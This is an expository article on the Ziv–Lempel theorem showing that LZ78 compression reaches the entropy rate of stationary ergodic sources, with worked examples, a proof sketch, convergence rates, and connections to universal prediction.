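# The Ziv–Lempel theorem: LZ78 compression reaches the entropy rate

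## What does the theorem say, and what does it assume?

LZ78, published by Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel in 1978, is a lossless compression method, so the original data can be recovered exactly. It cuts a sequence of symbols into phrases, each of which extends an earlier phrase by one symbol, and writes each phrase as a reference to the earlier one plus the added symbol. It starts with an empty dictionary of phrases and no information about the data. Even so, for a very wide class of random data, its output size per symbol approaches the smallest that any lossless method could achieve as the sequence grows, including methods designed with full knowledge of the data's statistics. The exact statement uses terms from information theory, the field Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

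### Sources and entropy

A source is a random process, such as repeated coin tosses, that emits symbols X1, X2, X3 and so on from a finite alphabet. The entropy of a single random symbol, measured in bits, is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, with 0.9 × 0.152 from heads and 0.1 × 3.322 from tails. A million tosses of this coin have a total entropy of roughly 469,000 bits, although recording them as zeros and ones takes a million bits.

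Most sources have memory, meaning that earlier symbols help to predict later ones, so single-symbol entropy overstates the uncertainty per symbol. The entropy rate H accounts for this memory. It is the limit of H(X1,...,Xn)/n as n grows, where H(X1,...,Xn) is the joint entropy of the first n symbols. For independent tosses, the entropy rate equals the single-symbol entropy. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Compressing stationary ergodic sources* describes a source that alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with a fair coin choosing the first symbol. Each symbol on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the first determines all the rest. The joint entropy is therefore 1 bit for every n, and the entropy rate is zero.

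The theorem assumes that the source is stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if the probability of any pattern is the same everywhere in the sequence. The biased coin is stationary, but a coin that wears down and grows more lopsided with every toss is not. In an ergodic source, the frequency of each pattern in a single output settles at the pattern's probability as the output grows, so the probabilities can be estimated from one long enough output. The biased coin is also ergodic. A source that picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed one, then tosses the chosen coin forever, is stationary but not ergodic. It is stationary because the chance of heads is 3/4 at every toss, but the frequency of heads in any single run settles at 1/2 or 1, depending on the coin.

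### From probabilities to code lengths

The rule of thumb linking entropy to file size is that an outcome with probability p should get a codeword of about −log₂ p bits, and it holds almost exactly.

One half of the rule comes from the Kraft inequality. A receiver can split a stream of codewords without separators only if the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. In a code where no codeword begins another, using "0" as a codeword rules out every other string that starts with 0, which is half of all strings, and a two-bit codeword rules out a quarter. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 reach the limit exactly (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1). Short codewords for some messages therefore require long ones for others. If q is 2^(−length), the average length of a code equals the entropy plus the sum of p log₂(p/q). The Kraft inequality ensures that this sum is never negative, and it is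 zero only when every length equals −log₂ p.

Arithmetic coding attains these lengths, apart from a small overhead. As University of Diyala (2023) course notes explain, the coder starts with an interval and narrows it with each symbol in proportion to that symbol's probability. With the 0.9 coin, heads keeps the lower nine tenths of the current interval and tails keeps the upper tenth. The sequence heads, heads, tails narrows [0, 1) to [0, 0.9), then [0, 0.81), then [0.729, 0.81). The final width, 0.081, is the probability of the sequence. Naming a number inside an interval of width P takes at most two bits more than −log₂ P. The coder adds these bits only once per file, so the overhead per symbol soon becomes negligible as the file grows.

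Huffman coding, the classic method from 1952, gives each symbol a whole number of bits. A symbol with probability 0.4 ideally takes 1.32 bits, but a Huffman code normally uses 1 or 2. For single tosses of the 0.9 coin, it needs at least 1 bit per toss, more than twice the entropy. Coding the tosses in pairs reduces this to 0.645 bits per toss, and coding them in threes reduces it to 0.533.

Shannon's lower bound applies to all such codes. As stated in Stanford's *Lempel-Ziv Compression* lecture notes, the best possible average length for a block of n symbols lies between H(X1,...,Xn) and H(X1,...,Xn) + 1. Dividing by n and letting n grow shows that the best achievable rate is the entropy rate.

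Reaching that rate with Huffman or arithmetic coding requires a model of the source, because the coder needs the probabilities before it can assign codewords or divide the interval. If the probabilities of heads and tails are swapped, an arithmetic coder for the 0.9 coin uses about 3 bits per toss, three times the size of the uncompressed record. A universal code is a single fixed lossless code that approaches the entropy rate of every source in some class without being given a model of the particular source. It is not obvious that such a code can exist for a class as large as the stationary sources.

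Other universal codes preceded LZ78. MIT OpenCourseWare credits the earliest to Fitingof. That method was asymptotically optimal for all sources with independent, identically distributed symbols and, after small changes, for all finite-order Markov chains (sources whose next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones). But according to TU Berlin's *Universal Source Coding*, universal coding existed only in theory before Lempel and Ziv.

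### The statement

Let X1, X2, ... be a stationary ergodic source with a finite alphabet and entropy rate H, and let L(n) be the number of bits that LZ78 produces for the first n symbols. Then, with probability 1,

L(n)/n → H as n → ∞.

The lecture notes *The Lempel-Ziv Algorithms* (2004) prove the theorem in this form for binary sources. "With probability 1" means that the result can fail for some outputs, as long as their total probability is zero. For example, a fair coin could in principle land heads forever, and LZ78 would compress that run to almost zero bits per flip even though H is 1.

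Convergence with probability 1 applies to the individual file being compressed, so it is stronger than convergence on average. Convergence on average requires weaker assumptions, though. Stanford's notes prove that the expected value of L(n)/n converges to the entropy rate for every stationary source, ergodic or not. With the two-coin source, LZ78 will end up using about 1 bit per toss if the fair coin came out of the bag and about 0 if the other one did. The average is 1/2, which is the entropy rate of this source, but no individual run ends up at that rate. In the terminology of Dębowski's *Lempel-Ziv code*, LZ78 is both weakly universal, meaning that it converges on average, and strongly universal, meaning that it converges with probability 1 for ergodic sources.

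LZ78 starts with no knowledge of the source, but in the limit it compresses as well as a coder that knows the source's true probabilities. By the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, −log₂ P(X1,...,Xn)/n also converges to H with probability 1 for a stationary ergodic source, where P is the true probability of the output. An arithmetic coder that uses P therefore has the same limiting rate as LZ78. Shannon proved convergence in probability for Markov chains in 1948, McMillan extended the result to all stationary ergodic processes in 1953, and Breiman proved convergence with probability 1 in 1956.

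The user of LZ78 does not have to supply any probabilities or say how far back the source's memory reaches. The next symbol may depend on the last one, the last thousand or the entire past. The theorem does require stationarity, ergodicity, an endless supply of data and a dictionary that may grow without limit. These are substantial requirements, since an archive that moves from English prose to program code to photographs is hardly stationary, and every real file ends. The theorem also does not give a length at which the output comes within, say, ten per cent of H, and convergence is slow.

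### One sequence and no probabilities

Ziv and Lempel (1978), in *Compression of individual sequences via variable-rate coding*, asked how far anyone could compress a single infinite sequence, without assuming anything about where it came from. Little of the paper concerns random sources.

Without some restriction on the encoder, any single sequence can be compressed to one bit. Merhav (2024), in *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory*, describes an encoder that represents one chosen sequence by the single bit 0 and every other sequence by a 1 followed by an uncompressed copy. This encoder is useless for every sequence except the chosen one, which Merhav compares to overfitting in machine learning.

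Ziv and Lempel restricted the encoder's memory. A finite-state encoder has s internal states. At each step it reads one symbol, emits a string of bits (possibly empty) and moves to a new state, and both the string and the new state depend only on the current state and the symbol. The encoder must also be information lossless, meaning that the starting state, the output and the final state together determine the input. This is a weak requirement. EPFL's *Notes on the Lempel-Ziv Algorithm* (2023) give an encoder that meets it but maps the infinite inputs aaaa... and bbbb... to the same output, 000..., so no decoder could tell them apart. Because the requirement is so weak, a lower bound for all encoders that meet it also applies to every usable finite-state encoder.

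To define the finite-state compressibility of a sequence, we start with the lowest number of bits per symbol that any information-lossless encoder with at most s states achieves on the first n symbols. We then hold s fixed and take the limit superior of this ratio (the highest level to which it keeps returning) as n goes to infinity. Finally, we let s go to infinity. The order of the limits matters because an encoder whose number of states could grow with the data could memorise the sequence, which would make the definition trivial.

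Two theorems pin this quantity down. Both involve c, the number of phrases into which LZ78 cuts the first n symbols. Merhav (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules*, restates them as follows, with α for the size of the alphabet:

- Coding theorem: LZ78 uses at most (c + 1) log₂[2α(c + 1)] bits.
- Converse: every information-lossless encoder with at most s states uses at least (c + s²) log₂[(c + s²)/(4s²)] + 2s² bits.

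The s² in the converse comes from a counting argument. Two different phrases can produce the same output string only if the encoder starts or ends them in different states. There are s² pairs of starting and ending states, so at most s² distinct phrases can share an output string. Since there are few short strings, the encoder must use long ones when a sequence has many distinct phrases.

For fixed s, the leading term of both bounds is c log₂ c, and the gap between them, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows. The gap can still be wide for a finite sequence. For a binary sequence with a million phrases, the converse shows that a ten-state encoder needs at least 11.3 million bits, while the coding theorem shows that LZ78 needs at most 21.9 million. In the limit, LZ78 compresses every infinite sequence at least as well as the best finite-state encoder, even one designed for that sequence.

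The entropy-rate theorem now follows by an argument that EPFL's notes sketch. Suppose the source is stationary and ergodic and an engineer knows its statistics. The engineer can build a Huffman code for blocks of b symbols that uses at most H(X1,...,Xb)/b + 1/b bits per symbol on average, and this bound approaches H as b grows. A machine with finitely many states can implement the code by storing b symbols and looking up their codeword. Because the source is ergodic, the machine uses no more bits per symbol on one long output than the expected number (if the source has a hidden period, the engineer may have to start the blocks at a suitable offset). LZ78 does at least as well as this machine in the long run, so its rate is at most H. The rate can't be lower than H, by the version of Shannon's bound for individual outputs.

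The argument depends on stationarity. *The LZ78 Source* (Sagan, Dembo and colleagues, 2025) constructs a non-stationary source from LZ78's dictionary. Every phrase gets a coin with a randomly drawn bias, and the coin of the phrase matched so far decides the next bit. If the biases are uniform between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an entropy rate of about 0.72 bits per symbol but a finite-state compressibility of 1 bit per symbol. For this source, matching the best finite-state encoder therefore doesn't guarantee any compression.

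There are also perfectly regular sequences that no finite-state encoder can compress. One example is the sequence formed by writing out all binary strings in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on). A very short program can print it, so its Kolmogorov complexity per symbol tends to zero, but its finite-state compressibility is 1.

The converse is informative only for encoders with few states relative to n, and LZ78 is not one of them, as Merhav points out in his 2024 article. LZ78 has to store the data it has seen, and the number of states this takes grows exponentially with n. EPFL's notes acknowledge that the competition between LZ78 and finite-state machines is therefore unfair. Restarting LZ78 with an empty dictionary after every k symbols solves this problem, because for fixed k the restarted algorithm is a finite-state machine, though a very large one. Its rate converges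 to the finite-state compressibility when n goes to infinity first and k afterwards. Practical programs have to reset anyway, as Merhav notes in the 2025 paper, because memory and computation would otherwise grow without bound. A program with a fixed k can learn from only a finite stretch of data before it restarts, so the exact limit in the theorem holds for an idealised LZ78 that never resets.

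### LZ77, LZ78 and their descendants

LZ78 followed two earlier papers by Lempel and Ziv. *On the Complexity of Finite Sequences* (Lempel and Ziv, 1976) studied how to measure a string's complexity by copying from its earlier parts. *A Universal Algorithm for Sequential Data Compression* (Ziv and Lempel, 1977) turned the copying procedure into a compressor, now known as LZ77. It keeps a sliding window of the most recent symbols, searches it for the longest match with what comes next, and sends the match's position, its length and the symbol that follows. LZ78 has no sliding window and refers back only to whole phrases in its dictionary, so it cannot use a string that occurred earlier across a phrase boundary.

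LZ77 and LZ78 came with different guarantees. The 1977 paper compared LZ77 with fixed code books on "constrained sources", which are non-probabilistic sets of strings typically defined by forbidding certain substrings. It did not prove convergence to the entropy rate. The key probabilistic result for LZ77 came in 1989, when Wyner and Ziv showed that for a stationary ergodic source, the length of the longest match in the last n symbols grows like (log₂ n)/H, in probability. Ornstein and Weiss strengthened this to convergence with probability 1 in 1993. *The Lempel-Ziv Algorithms* remarks that LZ77 has a weaker proof of universality than LZ78 but works better in practice.

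Both families are in daily use. DEFLATE, the method used in ZIP files and PNG images, is based on LZ77. LZW, Terry Welch's 1980s variant of LZ78, compresses GIF images, and telephone modems used another LZ78 variant called V.42bis.

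## How does LZ78 reach the entropy rate, and how fast?

### Coding and decoding thirteen bits

The lecture notes *The Lempel-Ziv Algorithms* illustrate LZ78 with the sequence 1011010100010. The algorithm reads from the left and ends a phrase as soon as the symbols since the last phrase form a string not yet in the dictionary. The first two symbols, 1 and 0, are both new, so each becomes a phrase. The next symbol, 1, is already in the dictionary, so the algorithm reads one more and ends the phrase at 11. The whole sequence splits into seven phrases: 1, 0, 11, 01, 010, 00 and 10.

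Each phrase consists of an earlier phrase or the empty string, plus one symbol, because otherwise the algorithm would have ended the phrase sooner. The encoder can therefore write each phrase as a pair made up of the earlier phrase's number (0 for the empty string) and the added symbol.

| Number | Pair | Decoder copies | Decoder adds | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | nothing | 1 | 1 |
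| 2 | (0,0) | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | (2,1) | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 5 | (4,0) | 01 | 0 | 010 |
| 6 | (2,0) | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 7 | (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The decoder receives only the pairs and rebuilds the dictionary as it goes. When the fifth pair arrives, the decoder already has phrases 1 to 4, so it copies phrase 4, appends a 0 and stores the result as phrase 5. Each pointer refers to an earlier phrase, so the decoder always has the phrase it needs.

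With 3 bits for each pointer and 1 for each added symbol, the seven pairs take 28 bits, more than twice the length of the input. Shor (2010), in *Lempel-Ziv Notes*, describes a version that uses fewer bits by widening the pointers as the dictionary grows. The first pointer takes no bits, since it can only refer to the empty string, the second takes 1, the next two take 2 each, and the last three take 3 each. The total falls to 21 bits, which is still longer than the input. As Shor says of a similar example, either the sequence is too random to compress much or it is too short for the method to work well.

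A million zeros compress much better. The phrases are 0, 00, 000 and so on, and each is one symbol longer than the last. The first 1,413 phrases cover 998,991 zeros and the rest form one more, for a total of 1,414. At 11 bits per pointer and 1 per added symbol, the output is about 17,000 bits, or 0.017 bits per symbol. A source that emits only zeros has an entropy rate of 0, and the number of bits per symbol falls towards 0 as the input grows.

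Even so, 17,000 bits is a lot for such simple data, given that the number "one million" fits into 20 bits. LZ78 cannot do better on any input of this length. Each new phrase is at most one symbol longer than the longest phrase before it, so n symbols always produce at least about √(2n) phrases. Lagarde and Perifel (2017) work out this minimum in *Lempel-Ziv*.

### The proof

The proof in *The Lempel-Ziv Algorithms* follows Cover and Thomas's textbook. It compares LZ78 with Markov models, whereas the original paper used finite-state encoders. Let c be the number of phrases in the first n symbols of a binary sequence. All logarithms are base 2.

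The first step is to bound the length of the output. A pointer takes at most log c + 1 bits and the added symbol takes 1. A further log n bits are enough to tell the decoder how wide the pointers are, so

L(n) ≤ c(log c + 2) + log n.

The second step uses the fact that the phrases are all different, except perhaps the last. There are only two binary strings of length 1, four of length 2 and eight of length 3, so a sequence with many phrases must include longer ones. The worst case is the sequence that lists all binary strings in order of length. Its first million bits contain about 70,700 phrases, which take about 1.14 million bits to encode with Shor's widening pointers. LZ78 therefore never expands a million-bit file by more than about 14 per cent. In general, c is at most n/log n times a factor that tends to 1, although this factor is still 1.4 at a million bits. Since c/n tends to zero,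 the terms 2c and log n become negligible per symbol, and only (c log c)/n remains.

The third step, Ziv's inequality, links the phrases to probabilities. Let Q be any Markov model of order k, which predicts each symbol from the k before it. Sort the phrases into groups, so that two phrases share a group if they have the same length l and the same k symbols, s, just before them. Let c(l,s) be the number of phrases in a group. These phrases are different strings of equal length that start from the same context, so only one of them can occur at any given place, and the probabilities that Q assigns to them add up to at most 1. If m numbers add up to at most 1, their product is largest when each of them is 1/m. The phrases in a group of m therefore contribute a factor of at most (1/m)^m to the probability of the whole sequence. Multiplying over all groups and taking logarithms gives

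−log Q(x1,...,xn) ≥ Σ c(l,s) log c(l,s).

The left side is the number of bits an arithmetic coder would need with Q as its model, ignoring the small overhead. If the groups are large, no Markov model of order k can give the sequence a high probability.

In the thirteen-bit example, k = 0 means there is no context, so the phrases group by length alone: two of length 1, four of length 2 and one of length 3. The right side of the inequality is then 2 log 2 + 4 log 4 + 1 log 1 = 10 bits, so no coin, however biased, produces this sequence with a probability above 1/1024. The coin that fits best lands on 1 with probability 6/13, and an ideal code based on it needs 12.9 bits.

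The example also shows what is still missing. LZ78's output depends on c log c, which is 19.7 bits here, while the inequality only delivers 10. The fourth step is to show that this gap, the cost of the grouping, vanishes per symbol. The gap equals c times the entropy of the group to which a randomly chosen phrase belongs. A context of k bits has at most k bits of entropy. The phrase lengths have an average of n/c, and a random positive whole number with a large average μ has an entropy of at most about log μ + 1.4 bits. The gap per symbol is therefore no more than about

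(c/n) × (log(n/c) + k + 1.4).

Since c/n is at most about 1/log n, the gap shrinks like (log log n)/log n for any fixed k. This gives an inequality for every binary sequence and every Markov model of order k:

(c log c)/n ≤ −(1/n) log Q(x1,...,xn) + ε(n),

where ε(n) depends on k but not on the sequence or the model, and tends to zero.

The fifth step introduces randomness by assuming that the sequence comes from a stationary ergodic source. Q is now the source's true probability for the next symbol given the previous k. The first term on the right is then the average, along the sequence, of minus the logarithm of each symbol's probability. By the ergodic theorem, this average converges with probability 1 to its expected value, the conditional entropy of a symbol given the k before it. LZ78 itself never uses Q, which appears only in the analysis.

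The last step is to let k grow. For every k, the limiting rate of LZ78 is at most the conditional entropy of order k, and these entropies fall towards H as k increases. The rate is therefore at most H, and Shannon's bound rules out anything lower. Here too, n must go to infinity first, with k fixed, so that the term k/log n in the gap vanishes.

Stanford's proof of convergence on average avoids the ergodic theorem by choosing Q to be the model that best fits the observed sequence. For any stationary source, the expected code length per symbol under this model is at most the conditional entropy of order k.

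### Why repetition is enough

LZ78 can reach the entropy rate without estimating probabilities because a predictable source has relatively few likely strings. A source with entropy rate H has about 2^(lH) typical strings of length l, so a dictionary of c phrases roughly covers the typical strings up to length (log c)/H. The next phrase will be about that long, and a pointer takes about log c bits, so the code uses about H bits per symbol. A 20-bit pointer stands for about 43 tosses of the 0.9 coin but only about 20 tosses of a fair coin, which can't be compressed.

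Merhav explains c log c in another way, by treating the c phrases as the letters of a very large alphabet in which each letter occurs exactly once. Each letter has a frequency of 1/c, so its ideal codeword has log c bits, and the c codewords together take c log c bits. A decoder would first need a list of the letters, but LZ78 avoids sending one because the decoder also uses each pair to add the next phrase to its list.

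### The speed of convergence

LZ78 converges slowly because it wastes some bits on each of its roughly nH/log n phrases. For instance, it writes out the added symbol in full even when that symbol is nearly certain. If the waste per phrase stays roughly constant, the redundancy (the excess over the entropy rate) is of order 1/log n bits per symbol. A billion tosses of the 0.9 coin give roughly 19 million phrases, so each bit wasted per phrase adds about 4 per cent to the output.

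For memoryless sources the exact behaviour was a long-standing open problem, which Louchard and Szpankowski (1997), in *On the average redundancy rate of the Lempel-Ziv code*, settled. They proved that the average redundancy is

(A + δ(n))/log n,

plus terms that shrink faster. The constant A depends on the source, and δ(n) is a small fluctuation. In the same year, Serap Savari proved an upper bound of order 1/log n for Markov sources. Bad luck with individual files plays little part in this, since for memoryless sources the variance of the redundancy is only of order 1/n. Nearly every long file has an excess close to the average.

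A code designed for a known form of source can approach the entropy rate much faster. Suppose the source belongs to a family with d unknown parameters, such as the bias of a coin. Jorma Rissanen showed that a universal code for the family can have a redundancy as low as (d/2)(log n)/n, and Effros (1993) extended this result to lossy compression. Each parameter contributes ½ log n bits because one can estimate it from n symbols to within about 1/√n, and writing down a number to that precision takes about ½ log n bits.

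For a file of n = one billion symbols, log n is about 30. If we ignore the constants, LZ78's redundancy is about 1/30 of a bit per symbol, or 33 million bits over the file. The code for a family with one parameter has a total redundancy of about 15 bits, and with a thousand parameters, about 15,000. Halving LZ78's redundancy per symbol requires doubling log n, which means squaring the length of the file, from a billion symbols to a billion billion.

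The fitted code has this advantage only if the source belongs to its family. Its overhead also rises quickly with memory length, because a binary Markov model of order k has 2^k parameters. On a billion symbols, Rissanen's formula gives an overhead of about 31 million bits for a model of order 21, close to the figure for LZ78. This comparison probably makes LZ78 look better than it is, since the bound in the proof also gets worse as k grows.

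### No rate holds for every source

Shields (1993), in *Universal redundancy rates do not exist*, proved that no code, including LZ78, can guarantee a redundancy of at most r(n) after n symbols for all the sources that the theorem covers.

A simple family of sources shows the difficulty. Suppose a source repeats a fixed string of N bits forever, from a random starting point. This source is stationary and ergodic, and its entropy rate is zero. Its first N symbols contain at most log N bits of uncertainty, since only the starting point is random. But a code designed without knowledge of the string must handle all 2^N possibilities, and any decodable code averages at least N bits over them. So for at least one string, the code uses N bits or more on average. If N is one billion, that is at least a billion bits for data with at most 30 bits of uncertainty. The code can begin to save bits only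 when the string repeats, and N can be arbitrarily large.

Shields's theorem is stronger, because a single source violates the guarantee repeatedly. As Dębowski (2015) states it, for any uniquely decodable code and any allowance ρ(n), in total bits, that grows more slowly than n, there is an ergodic source for which the code's expected output exceeds the entropy of the first n symbols by more than ρ(n) at infinitely many values of n. This is compatible with universality, since the redundancy per symbol still goes to zero for each fixed source, but no single bound on the rate of convergence holds for all ergodic sources.

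*Universal Redundancy Rates for the Class of B-Processes Do Not Exist* (1995) shows that no rate holds for B-processes either. These are the sources produced by applying a fixed, time-invariant coding rule to a sequence of independent, identically distributed symbols, and they include aperiodic Markov chains and many other standard models. Shields's own examples had zero entropy, but the counterexamples in this paper can have an entropy arbitrarily close to the maximum, so the problem is not limited to degenerate sources. A useful rate therefore requires extra assumptions about the source, such as a known limit on its memory.

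### The one-bit catastrophe

Another weakness is that adding a single bit to the front of an infinite sequence can change how well LZ78 compresses it. Jack Lutz and others had asked whether this was possible, and Lagarde and Perifel proved that it is. They constructed an infinite sequence w whose compression ratio, measured as (c log c)/n, tends to zero. With a 0 in front of w, the ratio never settles below 1/6075.

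The damage is easier to see in finite sequences. One of Lagarde and Perifel's constructions starts from a de Bruijn sequence, a string in which every pattern of a certain length occurs exactly once. They write out its first symbol, then its first two, then its first three, and so on. LZ78 cuts the result into these pieces, each one symbol longer than the last, which is the best possible case. Adding one bit at the front shifts the cuts, so phrases start at many different points of the de Bruijn sequence. Strings from different starting points have little in common, so LZ78 has to build a separate set of phrases for each. In a simulation with about 8 million bits, the number of phrases rose from about 4,100 to more than 200,000. For a sequence of a billion bits, they prove that the output grows from at most 960,000 bits to at least 3.8 million.

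They also prove that if a sequence of n symbols has c phrases, adding a symbol in front gives at most 3√(nc) phrases. A sequence with the minimum number of phrases, about √(2n), can end up with on the order of n^(3/4), which is far more, but its compression ratio still tends to zero as n grows. Only sequences that LZ78 already compresses rather poorly, with at least on the order of n/(log n)² phrases, can become incompressible in this way. The 3√(nc) bound is the best possible, apart from the constant.

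This is consistent with the theorems of Ziv and Lempel. In the limit, LZ78 does at least as well as every finite-state encoder, so if it cannot compress the lengthened sequence to zero, no finite-state encoder can. No finite-state encoder can compress the original w to zero either, because a single additional state is enough to handle the extra bit. LZ78 compresses w to zero only because its cuts happen to fall in the right places, and the extra bit removes a gain that the theorem does not guarantee. For a stationary ergodic source, the finite-state compressibility of the output equals H with probability 1, so LZ78 converges to H with or without the extra bit. The outputs for which the bit matters have a total probability of zero.

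## Does a universal compressor give a universal predictor or agent?

### Probabilities from the phrase tree

LZ78 produces a code rather than a forecast, but the counts in its dictionary can predict the next symbol. Suppose the algorithm is partway through a phrase of a binary sequence and has read the string z since the last cut. Let N(z0) and N(z1) be the numbers of earlier phrases that begin with z0 and z1. The predicted probability that the next symbol is 0 is then

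(N(z0) + 1) / (N(z0) + N(z1) + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep the probability above zero for a symbol that has not yet followed z. In the thirteen-bit example, the phrases are 1, 0, 11, 01, 010, 00 and 10. Four begin with 0 and three with 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 5/9. If that symbol is 0, one earlier phrase begins with 00 and two begin with 01, so the symbol after it is 1 with probability 3/5.

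The usual measure of such forecasts is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the symbol that occurred. This is also the number of bits an arithmetic coder would use for that symbol. The probabilities along the j-th phrase multiply to exactly 1/(j + 1), whatever the phrase contains, because nearly all the factors cancel. The total loss over c phrases is therefore the logarithm of 2 × 3 × ... × (c + 1), which is 15.3 bits for the seven phrases of the example. For large c its leading term is c log c, the same as for the length of LZ78's output.

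Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, studied a family of prediction rules that start from different assumptions about the symbol frequencies. They proved that the log loss per symbol differs from (c log c)/n by an amount that vanishes uniformly over all sequences, as long as the starting assumption doesn't nearly rule out any frequencies. For a stationary ergodic source, the average log loss therefore converges to the entropy rate with probability 1. On any individual sequence, the predictor does at least as well in the limit as every finite-state predictor, whose forecast depends only on the current state of a finite machine. The lowest loss such machines can reach equals the finite-state compressibility of the sequence.

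The proof also shows that, in the limit, a machine with M states beats the best predictor based on the last k symbols by at most (log M)/(k + 1) bits per symbol. For a thousand states and the last 99 symbols, the gain is at most about 0.1 bits per symbol.

*Universal prediction of individual sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) uses the LZ78 tree to guess the next symbol with as few errors as possible. It also relates finite-state compressibility to finite-state predictability, the lowest error rate that a finite-state guesser can reach. Compressibility limits this error rate to a range but doesn't determine it. For a binary sequence with a compressibility of 0.47 bits per symbol, the lowest error rate can be anywhere from 10 to 23 per cent. Tosses of a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads are at the lower end, since always guessing heads is wrong one time in ten. A sequence is at the upper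 end if 53 per cent of its symbols follow a known pattern and the rest are fair coin tosses at known positions.

### A good average is not convergence at every step

LZ78's predictions do not converge, even for the 0.9 coin. Whenever the algorithm reaches a phrase that no other phrase has extended, the counts for both outcomes are zero and it predicts 1/2. This keeps happening however long the record gets, but at most once per phrase. Because the phrases get longer, the effect on the average loss approaches zero.

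Counting heads would fix the problem for a coin. But Bailey proved in his 1976 Stanford thesis that no predictor's next-symbol probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1 for every stationary ergodic source. According to *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* (2008), Bailey assumed that a universal algorithm existed and constructed a process on which it failed. Boris Ryabko reached the same conclusion in 1988.

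In a simple example of the difficulty, a walker on an endless ladder either climbs one rung or drops to the ground at each step, depending on a fair coin flip. Each rung has a fixed label, a or b. The source emits the label of the rung the walker has just reached, or g for the ground. With a suitable random starting height, this source is stationary and ergodic. After the first g, an observer can always work out the walker's height.

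But when the walker stands on the highest rung it has reached so far, the observer has never seen the next label. The true probabilities are 1/2 for g, 1/2 for the label on the next rung and 0 for the other label. Any forecast is therefore off by at least 1/4 for at least one of the two possible labels. The walker keeps reaching new rungs, so for almost every labelling of the ladder, any given predictor is off by at least 1/4 infinitely often. The average loss hardly changes, because in a million steps the walker gets to about rung 20 and faces an unseen label only a few dozen times.

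Weaker forms of convergence are possible. According to *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* (2020), Bailey also showed how to obtain estimates that converge to the true conditional probabilities on average over time. But Ryabko and Ryabko showed that no single predictor achieves even this on every source, stationary or not, for which some stationary predictor's error goes to zero (*Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists is impossible*, 2015).

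### Which compressors give practical predictors?

In principle, any universal code yields a predictor with the right average loss. *Compression-based methods for nonparametric density estimation, on-line prediction, regression and classification* gives each string of length t the weight 2^(−code length), then divides by the total weight of all strings of that length to get probabilities. For binary data the total has 2^t terms, too many to add up even for a hundred symbols. LZ78's tree makes this sum unnecessary, but most compressors have no such tree.

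Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) showed in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that efficient conversion between a compressor and a predictor depends on the compressor being monotone, or order-preserving, meaning that its codewords are in the same alphabetical order as the texts. Their predictors predict the next token, a unit of text such as a word or part of one. A predictor whose expected loss is at most δ bits above the entropy of a whole text yields an order-preserving compressor within δ + 2 bits of the entropy. The extra 2 bits are added once for the whole text, not for each token. Conversely, an order-preserving compressor within δ bits of the entropy yields a predictor within δ bits.

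The first construction is arithmetic coding, which preserves order because it arranges its intervals alphabetically. The second feeds random bits into the decoder. If a text has a 20-bit codeword, random bits begin with that codeword with probability 2^(−20), so the decoder produces the text with at least that probability. As a model of texts, the decoder therefore has a log loss of at most the codeword's length.

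The predictor still needs probabilities for single tokens, which are easier to compute when the code preserves the order of the texts. For example, the code 00 → 0, 01 → 10, 10 → 110, 11 → 111 preserves order. Of the eight possible three-bit random strings, the first four decode to 00, the next two to 01, and the last two to 10 and 11. The six strings that give a text starting with 0 are consecutive, so the first symbol is 0 with probability 6/8. Given that, the second is 0 with probability 4/6. For long texts the list of random strings is enormous, but a binary search finds the two ends of a block in a small number of steps. If the code scrambles the order, the relevant strings may be scattered throughout the list.

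Without order, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography relies on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. A one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random n-bit seed into 2n bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Mazor and colleagues consider a source that emits the 2n bits first and the seed afterwards. A compressor can store only the n-bit seed, since the decoder can regenerate the rest, and this matches the entropy exactly. A predictor has to read from left to right, so it reaches the 2n random-looking bits before the seed that generated them. The loss of any efficient predictor therefore exceeds the entropy by at least about n bits. If one-way functions do not exist, even in a weaker sense, every efficient near-optimal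 compressor can be turned into a predictor with only a small additional error.

LZ78's own code does not preserve order. In the thirteen-bit example, the first phrase is 1 and the second is 0, so a later phrase that extends 1 gets a smaller pointer than one that extends 0. Arithmetic coding with the probabilities from the phrase tree preserves order and reaches the same limiting rate.

Another way to predict the next token works with any compressor. This shortcut appends each possible next token to the text, measures how much the compressed file grows, and gives a token that adds b bits the weight 2^(−b). Mazor and colleagues point out that this can introduce an error at every token. Suppose each token is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Files grow by whole numbers of bits, so the ratio of the two weights is always a power of 2. The closest ratio is 2 to 1, which gives probabilities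 of 2/3 and 1/3 and wastes 0.014 bits per token, or 14,000 bits over a million tokens. In contrast, a predictor built from an order-preserving compressor wastes no more than the compressor does over the whole text.

### Solomonoff prediction

LZ78 is universal for stationary ergodic sources. Solomonoff prediction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is meant for every source whose probabilities a program can compute, stationary or not. It takes a weighted average of all computable hypotheses, giving each hypothesis ρ the weight 2^(−K(ρ)). Here K(ρ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ρ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

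If the true source is μ, the average gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability. Taking logarithms shows that its total log loss is at most K(μ) bits above that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities, however long the data. LZ78's excess has no such fixed bound. On a billion tosses of a biased coin, it is in the tens of millions of bits, and it keeps growing with more tosses.

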